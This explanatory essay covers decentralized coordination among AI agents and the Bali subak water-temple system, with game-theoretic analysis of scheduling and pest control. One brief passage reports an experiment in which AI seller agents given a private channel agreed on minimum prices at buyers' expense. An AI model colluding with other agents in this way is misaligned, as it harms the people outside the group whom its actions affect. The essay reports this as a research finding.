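# Decentralized coordination among many AI agents

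## What does it mean to coordinate without a central controller?

In decentralized coordination, many agents fit their actions together without a central controller, meaning a single person or program that tells them all what to do. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement coordinate this way, as do traders in a street market. The agents may still share rules, a calendar or a meeting place. Game theorists and computer scientists worked on the problem long before AI agents were common. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, such as searching, buying, writing code or sending messages. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists the traits researchers commonly require of an agent: autonomy, reacting to events,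 acting on its own initiative, social ability and strong reasoning.

### Ten vans and one loading bay

Suppose ten AI agents each run a delivery van for a different shop. The shops share one loading bay, which fits one van at a time and has ten half-hour slots starting at 6:00. If two or more vans turn up for the same slot, one chosen at random unloads and the others drive home still loaded.

With a central planner, one program collects the position and load of every van and sends each agent a time to unload. All ten vans unload from the first morning. The planner can reassign a van's slot if it has a flat tyre, but if the planner breaks down, the agents receive no times.

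The shops could instead print a timetable once and do without the planner. On the first day, van 1 takes 6:00, van 2 takes 6:30, and so on, and every van moves along one slot each day. All ten still unload, and each van gets every slot once over ten days. The timetable is a shared protocol, a rule of interaction that all the agents follow without anyone assigning their tasks. It works badly when a van has the flat tyre, because that van's slot stays empty.

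If neighbours can exchange messages, the agents don't need fixed slots either. Suppose each van comes to the bay once every five hours, at a time its agent can shift. Each agent hears only from the agents whose vans arrive just before and just after its own. Every round, it moves its van's arrival part of the way toward the midpoint between those two arrivals. If the van ahead arrives 10 minutes earlier and the van behind arrives 50 minutes later, the midpoint is 20 minutes after the agent's current time, so an agent that moves halfway shifts its arrival 10 minutes later. When all ten agents keep doing this, the vans end up evenly spaced, 30 minutes apart.

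Engineers use this method, called DESYNC, to keep wireless sensors from transmitting over one another. No sensor has to know how many others there are. If one van left the round, the other nine would drift to gaps of about 33 minutes without anyone announcing the change. *Fast Desynchronization For Decentralized Multichannel Medium Access Control* (Deligiannis, Mota and colleagues, 2015) proves that a slightly modified DESYNC is a form of gradient descent, which here means that it reduces, step by step, the sum of the squared differences between the actual gaps and equal ones. No agent ever computes this sum for the group. The drawback is that large groups can take a long time to settle, as simulations suggest that the number of rounds needed grows with the square of the number of agents.

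Messages help less when agents have no rule for using them. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) describes two agents that endlessly pass a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm.

The remaining case is no communication. Each agent picks a slot and finds out on arrival whether anyone else picked it. Physicists and economists call this the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, after the cheap lunch places of Kolkata, where a labourer who found one full had no time to walk to the next. If all ten agents pick at random, the chance that nobody picks a given slot is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. The other slots each serve one van, so 6.5 vans unload on average. *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2010) gives the share for very large groups as 63%. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*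 (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) gives a figure of only about 37% when a clash means that nobody unloads.

Agents that learn from the previous day can do better or worse than this. Local adaptation means that each agent changes its behaviour in response to its own results and those of the agents near it. In the large groups that Ghosh and colleagues simulated, having every agent avoid all the slots that anyone used the day before cut the share of agents served to 46%, because everybody crowded into the few slots left. Another rule served 80%. Under this rule, each agent returns to its previous slot with probability 1/n, where n is the number of agents that used the slot the day before, including itself. Otherwise, it tries another slot at random. An agent that had a slot to itself therefore always returns to it.

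Ghosh and colleagues also describe a rule that involves no randomness. A van that unloaded today comes one slot earlier tomorrow, or at 10:30 if it had the 6:00 slot today. A van that failed to unload tries the same slot again. Within ten mornings all ten vans unload, and they continue to do so every morning after that, though each agent knows only whether its own van unloaded. However, the rule requires an agent holding the best slot to give it up for the worst one, which a short-sighted agent will not do. The settling time also grows with the number of vans, so ten thousand vans might need ten thousand mornings, or about 27 years.

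All the random-choice figures assume that the agents choose independently, but copies of one LLM often don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on the same model all started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. Ten such agents could easily all pick 8:00. A tendency to follow the popular choice makes this worse. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that the social scientist Giordano De Marzo and his colleagues measured this tendency in LLM agents and found that groups of 1,000 or more can reach agreement with nobody directing them. Agreement helps when agents must settle on a common standard, but if ten vans choose the same slot at a loading bay, nine go home without unloading.

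### Deciding, knowing and designing

People who call a system "decentralized" may be referring to who decides what each agent does, who holds the information, or who designed the rules. In the loading bay, these differ under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides when a van comes | Who knows what | Who designed the rule | Vans that unload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | The planner | The planner knows about all ten vans | The planner's owner | 10 |
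| Shared timetable | Each agent, by following the calendar | Everyone knows the calendar | Whoever drew it up | 10, if all turn up |
| Messages between neighbours | Each agent | Each knows two neighbours' times | The engineer who wrote it | 10, after many rounds |
| No communication | Each agent | Each knows its own results, perhaps also yesterday's crowds | Nobody, or whoever chose the agents' habits | 6.5 at random, 10 in time with the best habit |

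A system can pool its knowledge in one place without making its decisions there. *Proxifield* (2026) uses for comparison a standard experimental set-up in which an orchestrator receives every worker's plan and a summary of what the worker has seen, then sends back directives that each worker may overrule. The orchestrator knows the most but doesn't have the final say. In *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026) had three simulated robots read one shared board with everybody's results, while each robot kept its own policy and chose its own moves. They conclude from earlier work that shared communication does not settle whether a system is decentralized, and that it also matters where the authority to decide sits. This seems right, and the definition of a central controller used here follows it. Where the knowledge sits matters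 for a different reason, which the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous, namely that a planner can use only the information that reaches it.

The designer is easier to overlook, because the designer's work is often finished before the agents start. In one of the protocols that *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) tested, agents take turns in an order fixed from outside, and each picks its own role after seeing what the earlier ones produced. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the main agent with a shared record of findings and a task queue from which the other agents claim work as they like. Neither system has a controller once it is running, but each would stop without the turn order or queue it was given. Sometimes the agents and the designers are the same people, as in the fishing and irrigation communities that the political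 scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, or among the rice farmers of Bali, who settled their planting dates at meetings in water temples.

A test in Chopra (2026), *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, suggests that a designed rule can matter quite a lot even when nobody is in charge. Six identical AI agents, each trying to maximize its own catch, fished one simulated ocean for 35 rounds. In one version, they told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also shared a short statement of how they would change course if conditions changed, and a small program beside each agent combined its neighbours' statements before its next decision. Both groups reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The stock then stayed at 29 fish in the first group but recovered to 701 in the second, which earned $44,100 compared with the first group's $25,324. Chopra works on the project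 behind the second method, so independent replication would be useful. He also reports that in a supply-chain game, a controller with full information would have achieved lower costs than either method.

A designer can also keep adjusting a system while it runs. Polenakis and colleagues model a bar that keeps changing its prices to spread out its customers, as the owner of a loading bay might charge more for 6:00 than for 10:30. Customers still decide when to come, but the bar sets its prices to maximize its own long-run profit. The researchers ask whether such pricing makes the whole arrangement more efficient or only moves money to the bar.

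The largest recent example is hard to classify because only some of its coordination was central. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents had settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. The agents talked freely within their groups. OpenAI's staff formed the groups, gave them different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and had a program carry the best ideas from group to group. People therefore made the large choices about where effort went, although no person could have followed all the messages.

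Control also comes in degrees. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, built a kind of dial for it. A coordinator splits a problem into pieces and sends each piece, with a set probability, either to a team under a controller or to a team whose members decide for themselves whether to do it, split it or pass it on. In five of six cases some setting in between gave higher average accuracy than both extremes. I would not lean hard on that

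 result, since thirteen in-between settings competed against two extremes over two or three runs each, and the best of thirteen will often win by luck.

### What counts as a good outcome

Unloading only 6.5 vans out of ten is a poor result, but it can be stable. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If nine vans pick at random among equally good slots, the tenth has the same chance of unloading at any slot, so it can't do better than picking at random too. Random choice by all ten is therefore a Nash equilibrium. So is one van in each slot, because a van that moves lands on an occupied slot and halves its chance of unloading.

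The second equilibrium breaks down if 6:00 is worth more than twice as much as 10:30, because the agent with the last slot then gains by gambling on the first. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) notes that a small group of rational agents who meet repeatedly can still sustain one agent per place. In a large group, no agent can rely on what the others will do.

An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Random choice usually fails this standard because some slots stay empty while vans go home still loaded, and moving one of those vans into an empty slot would hurt nobody. A full schedule is Pareto optimal even if it gives the same van the 6:00 slot every day, so the standard is rather weak.

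When what suits one agent differs from what suits the group, the cause is often an externality, a harm or benefit that an agent's choice brings to others but not to itself. For example, an agent that sends its van to a slot another van already holds considers its own even chance of unloading but not the other van's loss.

The simplest measure of a collective outcome is the total gain, which here is the number of vans that unload. A second measure is how the agents share that gain. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes laboratory games in which people decide at the same moment whether to enter a market with limited room. Total entry settles near the efficient number, but individual behaviour stays hard to predict. The total doesn't show whether the same people lose out every time.

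Coordination that benefits every agent in a group can still harm people outside it. Suppose the ten agents agree to start at 4:00 to beat the traffic. Every van gains equally, but the residents above the shops lose sleep. Anthropic found a similar problem when it had three to eight AI agents sell the same goods, each for its own profit. When the sellers were given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, coordinating successfully at the buyers' expense.

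### Why the question is now practical

AI agents have begun to meet one another in large numbers. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half. Muse also shops for its users, and two copies trying to buy the last ticket to a concert are in the same position as two vans trying to get one slot. Failures to coordinate can be large as well as quick. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system of limited capacity, with no other means to coordinate, one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

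A planner might have prevented that, and so might a simple rule about taking turns. Choosing between them requires knowing when local adaptation is enough for a good collective outcome, and when central optimization causes failures that the agents would have avoided if left to themselves. Central optimization means choosing all the agents' actions, or one policy for all of them, to maximize a single measure.

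## What happened in Bali when the state overrode the farmers' planting schedules?

In the 1970s, authorities in Bali, Indonesia, told rice farmers to stop coordinating planting dates with their neighbours and to plant as often as they could. By the early 1980s, pests were destroying almost the whole crop in some areas, and the farmers went back to planting together. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* treats the case as a classic example of both how complex the farmers' knowledge was and how readily the modernizers dismissed it. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing, who was in Bali to study the history of its temples but found that the farmers preferred to talk about their failing rice.

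### Water and pests

Rice farmers who share a river have the same reason to spread out over time as the vans at the loading bay. A dry field has to soak before planting, so a farmer needs the most water at the start of a crop. If every farmer starts in the same week, the river cannot supply them all, and those furthest downstream run short.

But farmers also gain by planting at the same time. Insects, rats and plant diseases live on growing rice. When farmers over a wide area harvest at the same time and leave their fields fallow, these pests lose their food and shelter, and their numbers drop sharply. When neighbours plant at different times, the pests move from the harvested field to the one next door. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports that farmers who harvested at the same time lost around 1% of their crop to pests, compared with 50% or more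 where farmers cropped continually. The two groups also differed in how often they planted, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

Suppose four blocks of terraces share a river that can soak only two of them at a time. If all four start in the same week, the pests starve after the harvest, but two blocks run short of water. If each block starts six weeks after the one before, every block has enough water, but the pests can always find rice growing nearby. As a compromise, the two upper blocks could start together, and the two lower blocks some weeks later. Each pair then gets enough water and a shared fallow period, though pests can still move from one pair to the other. How well this works depends on the rain and the pest, so the best arrangement differs from valley to valley and from year to year.

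Water shortages and pests also harm different people. Upstream farmers take their water first, so when they take too much, only the farmers below them run short. But pests travel in both directions, so an upstream farmer whose downstream neighbour plants at the wrong time will lose rice too.

### Subaks and water temples

Balinese farmers coordinate through subaks, associations of farmers whose fields draw on the same water. Inscriptions mention subaks as early as the 11th century. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) reports that they have 50 to 400 farmers and cover from 4 to more than 800 hectares. Each subak elects its leaders and writes its own rules.

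*Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways of running irrigation that the farmers distinguish. Under *tulak sumur* ("reject the wellspring"), everyone plants whenever they like, which favours the farmers upstream. Under *kerta masa* ("lawful" or "good timing"), the members of a subak agree on a common irrigation schedule by consensus. Farmers regard tulak sumur as rare and a sign of trouble. In ten subaks that practised kerta masa, the researchers measured the flow of water and found that it matched the agreed schedules. Of 40 farmers asked to compare harvests, 39 said theirs were about the same as their neighbours'. Measured yields on test plots were also similar, typically within 5% of one another.

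A schedule for one subak is not enough if pests and water cross its borders. Subaks reach agreements with each other through a network of water temples. Lansing's *Priests and programmers* (1991) describes this network level by level, as do Brooks and colleagues.

| Shrine or temple | Who belongs to it | What people do there |
|---|---|---|
| Field shrine | One farmer | Make offerings where the water enters the field |
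| Subak temple | The farmers of one subak | Make offerings to the source of their water |
| Ulun Swi temple | Usually several subaks on one large canal, weir or spring | Match planting dates between subaks |
| Masceti temple | The subaks along a stretch of river, often a dozen or more | Agree on a cropping pattern at a yearly meeting |
| Temple of the Crater Lake | All the subaks that trace their water to Lake Batur | Bring yearly offerings, settle disputes, seek advice on new canals and tunnels |

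Two neighbouring irrigation systems on the upper Petanu river show how the temple network fits the land. The Bayad weir, a low barrier that diverts river water into a canal, feeds 100 hectares of terraces, and a single subak farms all of them. The subak has a shrine at the weir and one Ulun Swi temple above the fields. A few kilometres downstream, the Manuaba weir feeds 350 hectares and ten subaks. Each of the two main blocks of terraces has its own Ulun Swi temple, and both congregations also belong to a Masceti temple. Representatives of the ten subaks meet there once a year to decide what each will plant and when. Lansing and Miller conjecture that temples across the island broadly follow the ecology in this way, with larger institutions where water and pests connect more fields.

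The resulting schedule can differ between groups of farmers. In a rotation that Lansing describes, three groups all plant rice in the rainy season. In the dry season, one group has guaranteed water for another rice crop, a second grows vegetables and receives water every fifth day, and the third plants rice or vegetables, depending on how much water there is. The arrangement also changes from year to year. Videotapes of monthly meetings where the heads of fourteen subaks discussed their plans show the subaks synchronizing more after heavy pest damage and splitting into more separate schedules when the rains were light.

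Upstream farmers, who worried more about pests than downstream farmers did, had something to gain from their neighbours' cooperation and could offer water in return. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Within a subak, farmers near the top of the canals were about equally worried about both, while almost everyone further down named water. The contrast was stronger among six subaks that formed pairs, in which one subak got most of its water from the other. In those pairs, upstream farmers mostly named pests and downstream farmers mostly named water.

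Lansing and Miller conclude that a temple meeting needs no power of enforcement, because each farmer does better by following the schedule. That seems too strong for everyday life in a subak. Brooks and colleagues list fines for stealing water or missing work, and harsher penalties, including cutting off a farmer's water or expelling him. A regional network can cut off a whole subak. Farmers in upper subaks admitted to Lansing that they were often tempted to take a little extra water, and he knew of subaks that had become disorganized or collapsed. Farmers may keep to a shared planting date without enforcement, but apparently some penalty is needed to stop them from taking more than their share of the water.

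### The order to plant as often as possible

Indonesia imported almost a million tonnes of rice a year in the 1950s, and by the 1970s its government wanted the country to become an exporter. It turned to the methods of the Green Revolution, which had raised harvests in much of Asia with new rice varieties, fertilizers and pesticides. The programme reached Bali in 1971. The new rice ripened faster than the native kinds, so farmers could grow more crops a year. Consultants from the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, advised them to do so.

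Accounts differ on how far the state forced farmers to abandon the temples' planting schedules. In his 1991 book, Lansing writes that the authorities banned native rice varieties and legally required two or three crops a year. *Blind Beliefs in Bali* (Lansing and Puranam, 2021) describes softer pressure, with officials strongly discouraging the temple schedules and running competitions for the best harvest. Farmers who held back also risked being branded unpatriotic. In both accounts, officials wanted farmers to plant a new crop as soon as they had harvested the last one. By 1977, the new rice varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples had lost control of irrigation there.

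The officials do not seem to have known what they were abolishing. Dutch colonial administrators had also known about the temples, but they stopped noticing the temples' practical work once they had classified them as religious. The planners of the 1970s saw farming as purely technical and referred to a "rice cult".

At first the harvests improved. In *Socioeconomic Review of wet-rice farming in Munduk Gerih*, an older farmer recalls that his subak had wildly successful years in 1975 and 1976, when it began to grow a new variety called IR 5. The same review dates the pest outbreaks and water shortages across Bali to a few years later.

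Accounts differ on when the trouble began. Lansing and Puranam place the first official reports of "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations" a year or two after 1977. *Ritual as Feedback in Bali* quotes almost the same words but dates them to 1974. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* story, says one pest after another was infesting the paddies by the mid-1970s. According to Hinduism Today's *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989), yields dropped every time officials introduced another modern method, which is hard to reconcile with the good early harvests in the other accounts. Problems may well have reached different districts in different years as the new rice spread, but two accounts date the same reports at least four years apart, so one of those dates is probably wrong. The earlier date would mean that the damage appeared while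 many terraces still grew the old rice, whereas the later one leaves time for slower causes, such as years of spraying, to have contributed.

Plant breeders responded to each outbreak with a resistant rice variety, but each variety soon proved vulnerable to another pest or disease. The brown planthopper, an insect that sucks sap from rice plants, did less damage once farmers switched to a variety called IR-36. Then tungro, a viral disease spread by leafhoppers, overwhelmed IR-36. Another variety, PB 50, reduced the tungro but was vulnerable to a fungus, *Helminthosporium oryzae*. Meanwhile, planners dismissed the early reports as coincidence and urged farmers to spray more pesticide. Lansing and Puranam write that this worsened both the pests and the water shortages. Hinduism Today adds that the pesticides killed the fish and eels in the paddies and, according to the local hospital, several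 farmers.

The worst years are less disputed. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and in some areas pests destroyed nearly 100% of the crop. Balinese farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

By the middle of the decade, many farmers wanted the temples to set irrigation schedules again, even though the new rice had brought them cash. The Asian Development Bank had launched a large engineering scheme, the Bali Irrigation Project, in 1979, and its consultants attributed the farmers' request to religious conservatism. In 1984 Lansing told the bank that the losses came from breaking up the old system of water management, but he had little influence. In 1987 he and the ecologist James Kremer began work on a computer model of the rivers and fields, which persuaded officials after his arguments had failed to.

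The US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets* credits this research with changing the development agencies' advice, though the foundation had funded the work and so had some interest in the result. The farmers changed course before the agencies did. Lansing and Puranam write that harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to synchronized planting of their own accord, and the account in Hinduism Today also describes people gradually giving up the modern methods and going back to the temples.

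The bank's view changed too. In 1988 its evaluation mission interviewed leaders at the Temple of the Crater Lake and learned that they had helped to set up about 45 new subaks in ten years. The bank's project office had made little progress in opening new irrigated land, and the mission suggested that the office ask the temple for advice. The final evaluation called replacing the traditional system counterproductive and "the major factor behind the yield and cropped area declines" of 1982 to 1985.

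### What the episode compares

The government told every farmer to replant as soon as they had harvested, and it set no calendar to replace the temples' one. Because fields ripen on different days, farmers who do this soon drift out of step with their neighbours. In Balinese terms, the state imposed tulak sumur. It was as if the ten shops had dropped the timetable for their loading bay and told every van to come as often as it could. The episode therefore doesn't show that local scheduling works better than central scheduling, because the state never scheduled the planting centrally.

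The episode is therefore a comparison between an agreed schedule and hardly any schedule. The order still counts as central optimization, but it optimized only the amount of rice grown. By that measure fallow weeks were a waste, and the planners had no figure for how those weeks affected pests. Nobody tried the more interesting alternative, an office that used rainfall and pest counts to assign each subak its dates. Such an office might also have failed, but there is no way to tell from the Balinese evidence alone.

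However, according to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, the Asian Development Bank's project included a new irrigation schedule to match the short growing cycles of the new rice. The bank also called the temples' replacement a "bureaucratic solution", which suggests that officials took over at least part of the water management. A badly designed central schedule may therefore have contributed to the losses of 1982 to 1985. It probably did not start the trouble, because the bank launched the project in 1979, after reports of chaos had been coming in for some time, perhaps five years.

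The order also changed several things at once, so the outcome alone does not show how much of the damage came from lost coordination. The new varieties tended to be much more vulnerable to pests than the native ones. Growing three crops a year instead of two meant soaking the fields 50% more often, which strains a river regardless of when farmers plant. The pesticides killed the pests' predators as well as the pests.

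The recovery is better evidence about the cause, because the farmers did not undo everything. In 1994, with the temple system coming back, they were still growing Green Revolution rice and fertilizing it freely, and Lansing was working with agricultural officials on software to fit the new varieties into the old schedules. If harvests recovered while farmers kept growing the new rice, then the seed was not the whole problem, and common planting dates probably explain much of the recovery. The evidence is not conclusive, because no one kept a comparable group of subaks on the state's instructions, and farmers may have changed how they sprayed at the same time as they changed when they planted.

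### Who ran the irrigation in earlier centuries?

In Lansing's account, the farmers built this system themselves over about a thousand years, and kings had little to do with it. Several specialists on Bali reject that. *The precolonial balinese state reconsidered* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2003) argues that he could construct his "democratic" model of irrigation only by reading the sources selectively, and that the link between irrigation and the state should be re-examined. *Dams and Dynasty, and the Colonial Transformation of Balinese Irrigation Management* (Schulte Nordholt, 2010) draws on archives and long fieldwork in the former kingdom of Mengwi in southern Bali, and finds that large-scale irrigation there depended largely on the ruling dynasty. On this view, kings and lords had dams built, divided the water and judged disputes between subaks. They had good reason to do so, since bigger harvests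 meant more tax and more loyal subjects.

The critics also doubt that the temples were ever independent of the nobility. The Temple of the Crater Lake is the hardest case for Lansing's model because it stands at the top of the network. *Land Donations and the Gift of Water* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2011) disputes the usual description of this temple as a purely religious institution that coordinates the water, and traces it to noble immigrants from Java who were colonizing the island.

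In a 2012 reply, Lansing and Thérèse de Vet quoted 19th-century European visitors who wrote at length about princes collecting taxes and fighting one another, but described ordinary people digging and repairing canals. They also discussed a Balinese poem about the building of a dam, which Schulte Nordholt had used as evidence of royal involvement and they interpreted as evidence against it.

In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) was not persuaded by Lansing and de Vet's reply. She points out that they dismiss written chronicles that support her view as unhistorical, yet treat a poem that supports theirs as history. She also objects that they didn't explain their choice of old travel reports, and that they understated Schulte Nordholt's evidence by leaving out his earlier book. These complaints about method are fair and weaken the reply, but neither they nor the evidence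 from one well-documented kingdom can establish that kings controlled the water everywhere.

Brooks and colleagues find the evidence that the system developed from the bottom up more compelling, though they rely heavily on Lansing's own book. They add that a king is unlikely to have designed so intricate a system from scratch. They also consider the two accounts compatible, since central and local control could have coexisted before the Dutch conquest. Lords may have run irrigation in some valleys and farmers in others, or power may have shifted between them as small kingdoms rose and fell. A similar mix exists today. Lorenzen (2006) describes a government tax official who routinely attends meetings between subaks, although he isn't a member, and who has some influence there because settling conflicts between subaks is part of his job.

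This heated dispute is mainly about the centuries before Dutch rule. It matters less for the events of the 1970s, because the schedules that the state overrode then had been set at farmers' meetings. It does bear on the larger claim that such a system can arise with no central help. If a prince had the dam and the main canal built, the farmers below it still chose their own planting dates, but within a layout that somebody else had designed.

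### Were the temples themselves a central authority?

Even without kings, "decentralized" is a slightly awkward word for a hierarchy with one temple at its head. In *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, the cognitive scientist Galesic introduces a 1993 paper by Lansing and Kremer as a wonderful example of organization from below, though her title refers to centralized institutions. The two descriptions are compatible if the farmers created a central place to reach agreement for their own use. Lansing and Miller similarly call the temples a "centralized coordination device".

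The temples mostly centralized agreement among farmers, and no central controller ran the network for the whole island. Representatives of the ten subaks that farmed the Manuaba fields chose the planting dates there, and the one subak at Bayad chose its own. Lansing and de Vet insist that the farmers made the decisions while the priests performed the rituals, although newspaper accounts often say that priests managed the water. The Temple of the Crater Lake gave advice and settled disputes, but it controlled no irrigation system of its own.

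An individual farmer could find the difference hard to notice. Once a subak had agreed on a schedule, members who ignored it faced a fine, and according to a Balinese saying, the voice of the subak is the voice of God. Control was therefore fairly tight within a few hundred hectares but loose across the island. This system was closer to a federation than to independent farmers each watching only the neighboring field.

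### What caused the pest outbreaks?

The anthropologist Andrew Vayda has criticized Lansing's account on different grounds. He argues that Lansing decided early on that the loss of the temple schedules had caused the outbreaks and never seriously considered other causes. According to Hauser-Schäublin, Vayda's argument is that the two insects that did most of the damage after the Green Revolution, the brown planthopper and the green leafhopper, had been a much smaller threat before it. If so, the common fallow may not have been what kept them in check, because something else about the new farming could have turned them into major pests.

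Lansing and de Vet replied with colonial reports of rats and mice overrunning the fields. As Hauser-Schäublin says, this misses the point, because Vayda had asked about two particular insects and had not denied that Bali had pests before the 1970s.

Their other evidence is more relevant. They accept that spraying killed the insects that prey on pests, which would by itself help explain the planthopper outbreaks. They also discuss research from the neighbouring island of Java, where wasps that attack planthoppers were more plentiful in paddies planted at different times, so a shared fallow can starve the pests' enemies as well as the pests. But their own surveys of Balinese paddies in the 1990s found significantly fewer pests of every kind in the subaks that left their fields fallow together.

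Differences in area may explain part of the disagreement. Experiments on plots ten metres square are weak evidence about Bali, because insects can cross such a plot at once. In Java, synchronized planting controlled pests well on areas of 10 to 100 hectares with short fallows, but rather poorly on thousands of hectares with long fallows, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too slowly. The Bayad system, at 100 hectares, is at the upper end of the range that worked, and Manuaba, at 350, is somewhat above it. These figures suggest that a single planting date for all of southern Bali might have controlled pests less well than the farmers' patchwork of schedules did, even without considering the water it would have needed.

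Vayda's and Lansing's explanations can both be partly right. Spraying and vulnerable varieties could have let the planthopper multiply, and the end of the shared fallow could have given it food all year. The surveys of the 1990s make it unlikely that the fallow had no effect, but how much each cause contributed remains unknown.

### The subaks since then

The subaks survived the Green Revolution, and in 2012 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, added their landscape to its World Heritage List. Bali still had an estimated 1,559 subaks in 2019. The pressure on them now comes mostly from outside farming. Lorenzen and Lorenzen (2010) report that agriculture's share of the island's workforce fell from 61% in 1976 to 36% in 2008. More recent estimates are that Bali loses about 1,000 hectares of farmland a year to building and that tourism uses 65% of its fresh water. This is a harder problem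 for the temples than upstream farmers were, because hotel owners have no rice to lose to pests from neighbouring fields.

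## Why could farmers' local choices produce good harvests across a whole landscape?

A farmer at the head of a canal gets his water whatever his neighbours do, but pests give him a reason to plan his year around theirs. Lansing and Miller showed this with a two-farmer game simple enough to solve on paper. Two simulations, one of 172 subaks and one of 10,000 farms, model what happens when everyone adapts to their neighbours and nobody sees the whole river.

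### Two farmers and two planting dates

Suppose one farmer's field lies upstream of another's, and each must plant on date A or date B. The river can supply only one field at a time, and the upstream farmer takes his water first. A full harvest counts as 1. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer runs short of water and loses a share δ (delta) of his crop. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ (rho). For simplicity, pests do no damage when the dates match. In the table, the upstream farmer's harvest comes first in each cell.

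| | Downstream farmer plants on A | Downstream farmer plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer plants on A | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| Upstream farmer plants on B | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The two fields together yield 2 − δ with a shared date and 2 − 2ρ with different dates. A shared date is therefore better for the pair when the loss from pests, ρ, is more than half the loss from the water shortage, δ. The threshold is half because pests harm both farmers, while the shortage harms only one.

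When both farmers plant on the same date, the upstream farmer harvests 1 and would drop to 1 − ρ by moving to another date, so he is happy to stay. The downstream farmer harvests 1 − δ and would get 1 − ρ by moving, so he stays only if ρ is at least as large as δ. Planting together is a Nash equilibrium only under this stricter condition.

If ρ is smaller than δ, the upstream farmer wants to match his neighbour's planting date and the downstream farmer wants to avoid a match. In the only equilibrium, each chooses between the two dates at random with equal probability. Their dates then match half the time, so the expected total is 2 − δ/2 − ρ, midway between 2 − δ and 2 − 2ρ. Planting together gives a higher total under the same condition as before, ρ > δ/2.

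When pests are bad enough that neither farmer would gain by abandoning a shared planting date, choosing dates at random is still an equilibrium, but both farmers do worse than if they shared a date. They only need to know which date to use, and Lansing and Miller see telling them as the water temple's job.

Between the two thresholds, planting at the same time is best for the two farmers as a pair, but one of them won't do it. This happens, for example, when δ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4.

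| Arrangement | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Different dates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Each chooses at random (average) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Same date, upstream farmer bears a third of the water loss | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The downstream farmer refuses the shared planting date because he can raise his harvest from 0.4 to 0.6 by planting on a different date. He ignores the effect on his upstream neighbour, whose harvest drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The pest damage he causes upstream is an externality, as is the water shortage the upstream farmer causes downstream.

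In their 2017 paper, Lansing and colleagues confuse the two thresholds. They write that when ρ exceeds δ/2, both farmers get better harvests by cooperating, and cooperation is in each farmer's individual interest. The example contradicts this, because the downstream farmer still does better alone when ρ is 0.4 and δ/2 is 0.3. The mistake matters because it treats a condition for what is good for the pair as a prediction of what each farmer will choose.

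### Paying for cooperation with water

Lansing and Miller describe a way to close this gap. The upstream farmer can take less water than he needs and let the rest run down to his neighbour, so that they share the loss of 0.6. The downstream farmer will keep to the shared date if his part of the loss is no more than the 0.4 he would otherwise lose to pests, so the upstream farmer must bear at least 0.2, or one third of the loss. The upstream farmer prefers the shared date as long as his part is no more than 0.4, or two thirds. Planting together is therefore an equilibrium if he bears between one third and two thirds of the loss. A suitable split exists whenever ρ lies between δ/2 and δ, but it must be closer to half and half as ρ falls towards δ/2.

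The upstream farmer has little reason to be generous within that range. If he bears exactly one third, he harvests 0.8, the same as he would average by choosing dates at random, and his neighbour gets the whole gain. If he bears more, he still does better than with permanently different dates, but worse than with random choice. How much water he gives up therefore depends on what both farmers expect to happen if they fail to agree. He also has to keep his promise once the water is flowing past his field, and real subaks use fines to enforce this.

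In this game, worse pests can increase the total rice harvest. If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the downstream farmer no longer wants to plant on a different date from his upstream neighbour. The two can then settle on a shared date, and the total harvest rises from 1.3 to 1.4. This assumes that the worse pests still do no damage when both fields lie fallow together. The downstream farmer ends up with less rice, however, as his harvest falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while his neighbour's rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

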